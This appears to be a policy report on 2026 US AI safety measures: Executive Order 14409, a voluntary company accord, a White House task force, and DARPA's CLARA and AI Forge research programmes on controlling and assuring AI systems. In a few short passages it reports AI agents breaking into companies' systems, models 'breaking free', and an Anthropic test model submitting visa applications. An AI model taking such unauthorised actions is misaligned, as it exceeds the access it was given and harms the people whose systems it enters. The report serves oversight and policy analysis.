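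A recommendation in a plan does not provide funding, but DARPA and the National Science Foundation already had research budgets from Congress, so they could act on it without a new law. Someone then had to turn the three broad subjects into technical problems that a university team could work on, and decide how to choose the teams. This work led to AI Forge, which the three agencies run together.

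Naming a subject as a priority is probably the most useful thing OSTP can do for a new architecture, and nobody at the White House has to understand the design to do it. After the plan made control a presidential priority, a researcher with a new control method could cite it and argue only about the method, instead of first having to persuade a funder that the subject mattered. Someone whose comment helped to get "control" into the plan would still have to compete for funding like everyone else.

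### Executive Order 14409

The White House's main action on AI safety in 2026 began with an order about hacking, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose ability to carry out advanced cyber operations passes a threshold. Officials set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials.

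The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop the tests and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). This part of the order does not permit a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

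NIST's director and the president's science adviser both have consulting roles. OSTP's director is often also the science adviser, but the order does not mention OSTP.

Safety architecture plays almost no part in this scheme, because the threshold is based on what a model can do. Suppose a company puts a model that is very good at hacking behind a filter that blocks every attack. The model is covered if the NSA tests it alone, but may not be if the NSA tests it with the filter. Testing them together would give the company a strong reason to adopt better architectures. Outsiders can't tell which method the NSA uses, because the process is classified.

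The order's only opening for outside proposals was a short paragraph on grants, which did not guarantee any funding. It gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any existing grant programme had money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That phrase could mean using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which would fit the rest of the order, or finding flaws in AI systems. Only the second reading would help someone with a tool for testing safety architectures.

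The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might refuse to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal policy has shifted away from AI safety, such as whether a system acts on human values, and towards security against attacks. That shift is bad for a design like Scientist AI, whose main purpose is to avoid hidden goals. But companies that take part may face closer questions about their models' architecture, so a well-documented design could make the process easier.

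A presidential memorandum issued three days later dealt more directly with design. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A supplier could offer a proof checker as a way to make a system controllable, but the agency buying it would still have to decide how much control is enough.

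### The testing framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a way to measure advanced models' hacking abilities before release and reported that talks on the next steps had begun.

The White House was still withholding the text of the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and seems not to have released it by early December. Lawmakers had already criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on the secret safety measures.

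Because of the secrecy, designers outside the participating companies don't know what the framework measures, so they can't prepare for it. By contrast, they can read NIST's draft advice on benchmarks and adapt a test to it. The public also can't check whether a company that claims to have "completed government testing" gave officials the full 30 days or less.

### The companies' pledge

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

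The signatories promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems do what the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would try to keep their AI from hacking into technical systems or otherwise gaining access to them in unintended ways. Trump compared the document to a constitution, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

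The promise about auditors could matter more to safety architectures than anything in Executive Order 14409, because it concerns how a system behaves as well as how capable it is. To check whether a system does what its designers intended, an auditor needs a statement of that intention and a way to compare it with the system's behaviour. A company whose model worked behind a proof checker could give the auditor the safety rule, the description of the equipment and a record of every proof, whereas one that had only trained its model to behave well would have to rely much more on test results.

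### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. OSTP's director is not one of the four leaders.

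The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

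The last subject is the most promising for designers of safety architectures. A report on controlling models could compare kinds of design, explain the evidence for each and recommend research, much as the Action Plan did. However, the announcement did not invite the public to submit designs, and an advisory panel's recommendations are not binding.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If officials publish even brief accounts of such incidents, designers will learn which failures occur in practice and can check whether their architectures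 would have stopped them.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In a self-regulatory organisation, companies write and enforce their own rules, usually under some government supervision. American stockbrokers have worked this way for decades. Such an organisation could write the requirements needed for conformity assessment of an architecture, which no government agency has done. But if the six signatories ran it, they might write requirements that suited their own designs and made it harder for an unfamiliar one to qualify.

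Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require the government and other interested groups to take part.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on some. Kratsios attended, which is the clearest evidence of OSTP's involvement in the pledge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out what each company has agreed to do:

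| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

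These commitments are still voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so in January the auditor may have little to check the controls against. And because each company writes its own standards, two companies with very different levels of safety could both pass their audits.

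The dates do give outside designers a reason to approach the companies directly. All six must announce plans for technical controls by the end of December, and some may not have decided how to monitor their agents or limit what those agents can access. A small team with a working prototype and published test results might interest one of them, but a sale would not mean that the White House had reviewed the design.

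### Trust and evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It mainly criticizes Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, who get early access to some of the world's most powerful models.

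The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. They also have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

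This would be an improvement, but it would not make the assessors fully independent. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which already pays for much of these centres' work, so the centres might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. The companies' auditors have a similar problem, since each company will hire its own. Publishing the assessors' methods would help in both cases by letting other experts look for errors.

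The administration favors a voluntary system because it says heavy regulation would slow American companies. In the order, Trump credits the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep that lead. A voluntary system is also quicker to start, since officials finished the framework in about two months and a law requiring tests might have taken Congress years.

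Companies can be under pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this can happen has a good reason to share its next model when invited. The task force's leaders also warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility, though no new laws or rules were discussed at their meeting that week.

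Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer would be unwise to hand over an unreleased model without protection for its trade secrets, and the order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Publishing the test questions would help criminals and allow later models to be trained on them. The Congressional Research Service also expects that a large government collection of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

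The White House could keep its test questions secret without keeping the whole framework private. It could publish the steps a company goes through, the kinds of ability officials measure, the rules for choosing trusted partners and a list of the models tested. NIST already hides the test data for its AI Technology Evaluation but publishes the rules and scores. The accord needs even less secrecy, because an auditor can say in a summary whether a company's controls worked without revealing how to get round them. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

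## How DARPA judges a research proposal

The AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead new research on controlling AI systems, but it did not specify which designs to fund. DARPA makes those choices separately for each programme. A programme manager recommends proposals, and the director of one of DARPA's technical offices decides which to fund.

### The Heilmeier questions

DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for the purpose. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* presents them as a way to decide "how much risk is worth taking", and Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* lists all eight. The inventor of the chemical plant's proof-checking design might answer them like this:

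| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? | Stop an AI system from opening the wrong valve |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Operators approve each command, which is slow and tiring |
| What is new, and why should it work? | The AI must prove that each action is safe, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one |
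| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | The armed forces run fuel depots with similar equipment and could operate them with fewer people |
| What are the risks? | The description of the plant may be wrong, or the AI may find proofs too slowly |
| How much will it cost? | $1.8 million |
| How long will it take? | Two years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Proofs for 50 per cent of safe actions after one year and 90 per cent after two, with no dangerous action accepted |

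The last question is especially useful for a safety architecture because the inventor has to decide before starting what would count as failure. Requiring only that the system be "trustworthy" would be too vague, because no result would clearly count as failing.

Programme managers answer these questions for a whole programme, but outsiders can help them. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office typically gives priority to short studies and experiments that could lead to new programmes and that ideally help a manager answer some of the Heilmeier questions. The office might therefore be more interested in a short test of how quickly current language models find proofs than in a plan to build the whole system.

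### From the call to the full proposal

Once a programme has approval, its manager drafts a solicitation. Lawyers, security staff, contracting staff and the office director then check the draft under DARPA's instruction for broad agency announcements, or BAAs (DARPA, 2024). A staff guide gives the detailed procedure (DARPA, 2023). DARPA may use a BAA only if it expects proposals with different technical approaches, which helps people with unusual designs. For a BAA on a single programme, the manager names the reviewers before DARPA publishes the call, which makes it harder to choose reviewers who will favour a particular proposal.

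Until proposals arrive, DARPA encourages the programme manager to talk to possible proposers. The manager can't pass one team's technical ideas to another and must share any new information about the programme's goals with everyone. After a team submits its proposal, all contact goes through a contracting officer, so a researcher who isn't sure whether a design fits should ask the manager before then.

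Many calls invite an abstract before the full proposal. Under the 2023 guide, the manager has 30 days to answer each abstract that follows the rules, and must state whether DARPA is interested and, if it isn't, why. Unless the call requires teams to pass the abstract stage, a team can submit a full proposal even after a discouraging answer. Submitting an abstract is probably the easiest way to get an official's written opinion of a new architecture, although it covers only whether the idea suits the programme.

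A full proposal contains a technical plan, a budget and a good deal of administrative paperwork. DARPA judges it on three criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. **Scientific and technical merit.** The approach should be new and feasible, the team should be able to carry it out, and the plan should identify the main risks and how to reduce them.
2. **Contribution to DARPA's mission.** The work should help the United States create technological surprises or avoid suffering them. Reviewers also consider whether the team's intellectual property terms would stop the government from using the result.
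3. **Cost or price.** The budget should be realistic for the work.

DARPA's three standard criteria don't include whether a design would make AI safe, though a programme manager can add other criteria to a broad agency announcement (BAA). Safety therefore matters only as far as the BAA makes it a goal. A clever proposal for protecting users of a companion chatbot could score well on merit and still be rejected because it does little for national security.

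### Who reviews, and what losers learn

Government employees review the proposals. They can ask outside experts for technical advice on parts of a proposal, and those experts must keep the proposal confidential. Anyone with a financial interest in a proposal must stay out of its review, so an official on loan from Stanford can't review a proposal from Stanford.

If DARPA expects any award under a BAA programme to exceed $2 million, at least three reviewers must read each proposal. For smaller awards, the office director can allow a single reviewer, who may be the programme manager. The guide says reviews should generally take no more than two weeks. In its sample schedule, the office director makes the final decision 28 days after proposals arrive.

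Reviewers list each proposal's strengths and weaknesses and decide whether it is "selectable". They must give reasons, and a comment such as "Excellent" isn't enough. The programme manager can disagree with them but must explain why in writing. The office director has the final say and can replace the manager's choices.

DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* (2024) states that reviewers for all BAAs don't compare proposals with each other, because the teams aren't all offering to do the same work. But money is limited, so the manager has to choose among the selectable proposals, considering the budget and the balance of the programme. Some good proposals may therefore be turned down.

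Unsuccessful teams can ask for an informal feedback session, where officials discuss the strengths and weaknesses of their proposal, such as a cost estimate that reviewers doubted. The officials cannot reveal who reviewed the proposal, how it ranked, how many proposals DARPA received or how many won.

### Calls on a set topic and office-wide calls

Most of DARPA's programmes have a set topic and specific targets. Each technical office also keeps a more general call open for ideas that its programmes don't cover. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) opened on 28 August 2026 and accepts submissions until 27 August 2027. Its topics of interest include "complex, dynamic, and intelligent systems", a category broad enough to include many safety architectures.

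The office wants "revolutionary" ideas and excludes research that mainly makes evolutionary improvements. Making an existing filter catch 97 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 95 would probably be evolutionary, while a filter proven to catch every request of a certain type might be revolutionary. Many new architectures are harder to classify because they combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. The proposer has to persuade DARPA that the combination achieves something the parts alone could not.

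An idea must also fit the office's current investments without duplicating any of its programmes. DARPA strongly encourages people to discuss their ideas with its programme managers.

Researchers must first submit an executive summary or abstract. DARPA tries to answer within 30 days, and a lead researcher can have only one submission pending at a time. If DARPA hasn't answered within 60 days, the researcher may submit another. A full proposal must include DARPA's answer, even a discouraging one, or DARPA will reject it without review. For proposals of up to $2 million, teams that accept DARPA's standard terms can receive an award within 30 days of learning they were selected.

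DARPA excludes work whose research is complete, as well as ideas that it or another agency has already agreed to fund. DARPA is therefore a poor place to seek an official opinion on a finished design. A proposal needs an open question, such as whether the proof checker still works when the plant has 10,000 valves instead of ten.

### CLARA and its definition of assurance

In February 2026 DARPA asked for new AI architectures under its Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) programme. The programme aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Machine learning can handle photographs and ordinary language, but it is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its use in critical military systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry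 for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Automated reasoning can show every step behind a conclusion, but it works on a narrower range of problems and can take too long to be practical.

DARPA's CLARA solicitation, as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans". Both must come from automated proofs and from vetted pieces of logic that fit together in layers. This definition is much narrower than the usual one, which is justified confidence that a system has some stated property. Three million test runs without a failure could justify confidence in a system, but they would not count as assurance under CLARA because they provide neither a proof nor an explanation.

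The programme manager, Benjamin Grosof, gave an existing system, DeepProbLog, as an example of how the two kinds of AI can work together (Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). In a common demonstration of DeepProbLog, a neural network takes pictures of two handwritten digits as input and estimates how likely each is to be a 0, a 1 and so on. Logical rules use those estimates to calculate the probability of each possible sum. If the system gets the sum wrong, the correction passes back through the rules to the neural network, so the rules help to train the network as well as to produce the answer.

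Combining logic with probability can require an enormous amount of calculation. Suppose a system has to reason about 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. A table with the probability of every combination would need 2^600 entries, which is more than 10^180. But if the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups are independent of each other, the system needs only 60 tables with 2^10 entries each:

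60 × 2^10 = 61,440

Grosof used this example to show how structure can make the problem manageable. The saving depends on the groups being independent, but a single power cut in a chemical plant could affect all 60. When asked what happens if nobody knows the structure in advance, DARPA replied that learning it was one of the programme's technical challenges.

### CLARA's targets

The programme has a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Most teams develop new combinations of learning and reasoning, and others build a software library that connects the results. No organisation can win both kinds of work. Grosof's presentation gives these targets:

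| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | The same |
| Kinds of AI in the combination | At least one of machine learning and one of automated reasoning | At least two of machine learning and one of automated reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when the system answers questions | Polynomial in training as well |
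| Reliability on the combined task | Better than the best conventionally built system | The same |
| Training data needed for a new task | No target | Less than the best existing method needs |
| Software library | Works with all the teams' tools in chosen test patterns | The same |

Polynomial time means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it grows with the square, for example, doubling the problem's size quadruples the computing time. With exponential growth, adding a single statement could double the time.

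A "fully verifiable" system can still be wrong, because its proofs show that answers follow from its rules and data, which may be false. If the best existing system makes mistakes in 8 per cent of cases, a new one with the same error rate can meet the first target, as long as it gives a proof for each answer. When an answer is wrong, an engineer can read the proof, find the bad rule and change it, which is very difficult with an ordinary neural network.

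CLARA also leaves some of the hardest decisions to people. One of Grosof's examples is a weapons system with a built-in rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A questioner asked what probability that terrorists were using a school would be high enough for such a system to allow an attack near a bus. DARPA answered that CLARA focused on producing probabilities and information about how far to trust them. Commanders would still have to decide what probability was high enough.

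### Who checks CLARA's results

A separate team does what DARPA calls independent verification and validation. Each research team proposes a problem, the data to use and an existing system to beat, and the verification team checks the research team's results against these. In each phase, the verification team also sets a hackathon in which the research teams use the shared library to solve a problem they did not choose. The winner of each hackathon gets about $30,000.

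This is much better than letting the teams mark their own work, but a team still has a reason to propose an easy problem or a weak rival. The verification team should limit this by helping to identify the error rate to beat, and the hackathons provide a further check.

The other weakness is that the verification team may not be entirely independent. According to Grosof's presentation, it may start before the research teams and work on a general reasoning system that they could build on. If they do build on it, the verification team will partly be checking work based on its own software, and may be slow to notice faults that their software shares with its own.

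### Designs that fell outside the call

DARPA mainly distinguished proposals by whether reasoning was part of the learning system or separate from it. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) criticises the common practice of "tacking" reasoning tools onto a language model and calls it an "importantly limited" safeguard. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) adds that, in this practice, the model often sends requests to an external reasoning system.

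By that test, the chemical plant's architecture probably fell outside the call, because its language model sends each proof to a separate checker. A new version might have qualified if logical rules also helped train the model and select its actions. Scientist AI would also have had difficulty, because it estimates probabilities with a neural network, and a CLARA entry needed at least one recognised kind of automated reasoning as well.

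DARPA's preference differs from the advice of several companies, which told NIST to put at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Both approaches may be right because they serve different aims, and a cautious designer could use both. An outside checker can block a bad action even if the model is badly flawed, and engineers can keep the same checker when they change models, but it can't show why the model proposed the action. Reasoning inside the model might show that, but engineers would have to trust a larger and newer piece of software.

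DARPA's answers to questions also clarified several less obvious cases:

| Proposed work | DARPA's answer |
|---|---|
| Large language models | Allowed, as a type of neural network |
| Robots that act in the physical world | A suitable application |
| An entirely new kind of learning or reasoning | Appropriate if it helps to meet CLARA's goals |
| One learning method joined to one reasoning method | Enough for Phase 1 but not for Phase 2 |
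| Special hardware for verification | Not the focus, which is software |
| A problem that relies on proprietary data | Strongly discouraged |
| Rules that experts supply in advance | Teams should not assume that they will have them |

The budget also limited what teams could propose. DARPA would not supply models or computing power, so teams had to pay for both from an award of at most $2 million. That is enough for a small research group to build a prototype but far too little to train a frontier model, so even a successful CLARA project would leave open whether its architecture worked at the largest scale.

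### CLARA's timetable and awards

DARPA ran CLARA under a fast procedure called Disruptioneering. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025) sets the general rules. The agency then publishes separate calls, or "disruption opportunities", on particular subjects, some of them unrelated to AI. For example, *Cathode Advancements in Science and Technology for Oxygen Resistance (CASTOR)* (2026) offered up to $900,000 for work on a part for satellite engines.

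Each call stays open for at most 60 days, and DARPA aims to start the research within 120 days of posting the call. The announcement calls the posting date "idea inception", so the 120 days exclude any time the programme manager spent preparing the call. All the awards are other transactions (OTs) for prototypes, which are funding agreements outside the ordinary procurement regulations, so DARPA can skip the usual rule that a BAA must give proposers at least 45 days to respond.

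CLARA went slightly over both limits. DARPA published the call on 10 February, with an optional one-page abstract due on 2 March and full proposals due on 10 April. The abstract had to answer only three of the eight Heilmeier questions. DARPA later moved the proposal deadline to 17 April and the target award date to 16 June, 66 and 126 days after the call opened. This schedule is still very fast for government research funding, but it gave newcomers little time to find partners and register as government suppliers.

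The $2 million limit applied to each winning team and covered both phases. DARPA did not say how many teams it would fund. As of early December 2026 there seemed to be no public list of winners, so outsiders could not tell which architectures DARPA had chosen. If the work began in late June as planned, the first phase will end around September 2027 and the second around June 2028.

### Earlier assurance programmes

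DARPA has worked on both halves of CLARA's definition before. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012, focused on verifiability. Researchers rewrote important software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and proved that key parts of it met their specifications. Professional hackers then attacked the helicopter's system but couldn't interfere with the flight controls, even when testers let them start from inside one part of the system.

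That was a strong result for a safety architecture, because a hired team of attackers tested the design on a real aircraft. But the proofs covered conventional software, whose behaviour is much easier to specify exactly than a language model's.

From 2017 to 2021, teams in the Explainable AI programme built ways for machine learning systems to give reasons for their outputs, tested them on users, and produced a collection of free software for other researchers. Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on some tasks. An explanation that people like may not help them catch a mistake, and CLARA's requirement for a logical proof is one response to that problem.

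Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is the program most similar to CLARA. Like CLARA, it combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, mainly to make autonomous systems trustworthy. In Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*, ANSR's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". Establishing that confidence is harder than proving that a system obeys a written rule, because nobody has fully written down what the system should do.

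DARPA chose several teams for ANSR, including one at the University of California, Los Angeles. There is much less public evidence of what ANSR has delivered than of what the two older programmes did. ANSR had evidently not solved the problem of combining learning and reasoning, since DARPA still regarded it as open when it launched CLARA. Awards for this kind of work can be larger than CLARA's. Maryland Today's *To Build Better Robots, UMD Researchers Are Making Them Think More Like* describes a $2.8 million award to the University of Maryland for symbolic reasoning in autonomous systems.

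### Does the 2025 order on grants apply?

In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which requires a senior political appointee at each agency to review new funding announcements and discretionary grants. The recommendations of expert reviewers are only advisory. Agencies must also write grant terms that make it easier to cancel a project that no longer fits their priorities.

The order probably doesn't cover CLARA's awards. It concerns grants and similar assistance, but CLARA uses OTs for prototypes, which DARPA's 2023 guide separates from "assistance-type" awards. Whether the order covers awards under the office-wide BAA is less clear, because that BAA offers several types of agreement. A cooperative agreement, which is much like a grant but with closer government involvement, is the most likely to be covered. An OT for research is a borderline case because DARPA's guide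 groups it with grants.

Even where the order applies, it would change less at DARPA than at agencies that usually follow the advice of outside scientists, because DARPA's reviewers have never had the final say. The official who overrules them is normally the director of a technical office. Under the order, a political appointee would also have to approve the award. A team applying for a cooperative agreement may want to ask whether this will delay funding and on what grounds DARPA could later end the project.

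### What an award shows

DARPA can sensibly fund a design that it expects to fail. Suppose it pays for ten safety architectures, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The programme as a whole is more likely than not to produce something useful, even though each project will probably fail. The programme's chance of success could be lower than this, because ten teams that depend on the same reasoning software might all fail for the same reason. Winning one of these awards is not evidence that a team's design will probably work.

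The standard for selecting a proposal is also lower than the standard for judging an architecture safe. Under the Disruptioneering rules, a proposal is selectable if its positive aspects outweigh its negative ones and it doesn't need extensive negotiation or rewriting. A reviewer could find a proposal selectable even if its architecture had a serious unsolved flaw, as long as the team had a good plan for investigating it.

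A project can receive full payment without succeeding. Payments under DARPA's CLARA program depend on milestones such as reports, demonstrations and attendance at joint events, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. In its office-wide BAA, DARPA says its newer, faster calls tie payment to carrying out the research "rather than meeting aggressive metrics" because it wants people to propose riskier ideas. A team could do everything it promised, find that its architecture doesn't work, and still be paid in full. That finding would be useful to other researchers if the team published it.

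A second-phase award is somewhat better evidence than a first, because DARPA can consider the Phase 1 results before it funds more work. But the decision also depends on whether money is available, so a project that stops after 15 months may not have failed.

The verification team's results would be the most informative evidence, especially if they included the failures and named the system each team had to beat. A buyer could then see whether an architecture made fewer mistakes than that system on a particular problem and needed less training data. DARPA's standard terms for BAAs require teams to get its clearance for press releases and other publicity about such results, even when the researchers are free to publish their scientific papers.

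## AI Forge, the university programme of DARPA, NSF and CAISI

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, and pays American universities to work on the programme's problems. It asked AI companies and defence agencies to help define those problems, whereas it chose CLARA's technical problem on its own.

### Who set the agenda

In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the research that national security needs. DARPA was looking for problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge for DARPA, says in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) that "the market will not solve this organically".

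DARPA also drew on the AI Action Plan and talked to the people who wrote it. On 1 June DARPA published fifteen challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, the three areas the plan had named. In AI Forge, control includes making a system reliably do what its operators intend.

DARPA revises the list of challenges every six months. The second list has nine challenges in four areas, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform. The new area is AI assurance, which now includes a problem previously listed under interpretability, how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. Another challenge on the second list is to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. A team that loses in one round can try again in the next, but its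 idea has to fit a challenge on the current list.

### What a challenge asks for

One of the first fifteen challenges was to build evaluations that credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in real use. DARPA wants "dynamic and interventional" tests, in which testers change the conditions while the agent is working and see what goes wrong, because it thinks harder questions alone would not be enough. It also wants ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which an average score can hide.

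Suppose a pump at the chemical plant fails about once in 10,000 hours, and the language model responds dangerously to one pump failure in five. In ordinary operation, engineers would see one dangerous response about every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. But if they make the pump fail in a simulator 100 times, they should see about 20 dangerous responses in a few days. They can then combine that result with the pump's known failure rate:

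1/10,000 × 20/100 = 1/50,000 per hour

This figure covers only pump failures, and its accuracy depends on the simulator's. A convincing proposal would therefore include a check on the evaluation. The team might use its simulator to forecast how often an agent will fail at a real training site, and then run the agent there. If the forecast is 4 per cent and the agent fails 5 per cent of the time, the evaluation works quite well, even though the agent may not be good enough to use. If a standard benchmark had suggested a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the team would also have shown that its method predicted the agent's failures more accurately than the benchmark did.

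This challenge requires the evaluation itself to be new. Someone with a new architecture could propose it as a test system for the evaluation, but would probably do better with one of the other control or robustness challenges, several of which call for new designs. The second list has no challenge called predictive evaluation, but its challenge on maintaining assurance over time seems to cover some of the same topics.

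### From joining the forum to the final demonstration

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum through which universities, companies and agencies take part. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the selection process, which has seven main steps for a university:

1. **Join the forum.** A university applies online. It doesn't need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.
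2. **Send an abstract.** When a round opens, Riverside Research sends members the solicitation. A team replies with an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. It attaches a letter of endorsement from the university's administration, the CVs of its key people, an estimate of the resources it needs and a list of any existing intellectual property it would use.
3. **Wait for the first choice.** The governing council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, picks some of the teams to go further.
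4. **Present on Pitch Day.** The lead investigator or a co-lead presents the project, preferably in person. The university generally pays for the trip.
5. **Wait for the final choice.** The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research notifies every team that presented.
6. **Negotiate.** Riverside Research agrees a subcontract with each winning university.
7. **Do the work.** The team has twelve months, and then demonstrates its results to the council.

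A university whose lawyers review contracts slowly could have trouble at the sixth step. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what usually caused the delay.

Marge's outline of AI Forge includes shared infrastructure for testing, but the published steps end with researchers showing their own work. This seventh step gives weaker evidence than CLARA's checks by a separate team. If the researchers also choose the examples, the council may see an architecture only where it performs well.

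### Who can apply, and on what terms

Only American universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and most other government research centres can't take part even as partners. Companies and consultants can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, so an inventor outside a university would need an academic to lead the project. LawZero, as a Montreal nonprofit, could not enter Scientist AI on its own.

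The lead investigator and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. The lead must also spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on the project for the whole year. Foreign researchers without permanent residence can work on a project once they have government approval, but only leads and co-leads may present on Pitch Day. A doctoral student on a visa who invented the architecture therefore could not present it to the council.

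Each university may submit one abstract per round. If it submits two, only the first that follows the rules is evaluated. If ten research groups at a university want to apply, nine will be eliminated before DARPA sees their proposals, and the administrators who choose may prefer a well-known laboratory to an unusual design. A researcher who isn't chosen can still join another university's team, which doesn't count towards the researcher's limit or the home university's. The same person can be co-lead on any number of abstracts.

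The results must carry a permissive open-source licence. GovSignals recommends Apache 2.0, which lets anybody use, change and sell the software, and includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Teams can use a similar licence if the government agrees. Other researchers can test and improve a design without asking permission. However, the largest AI companies could also use it for free, which makes the requirement less attractive to an inventor who hopes to build a company around the design.

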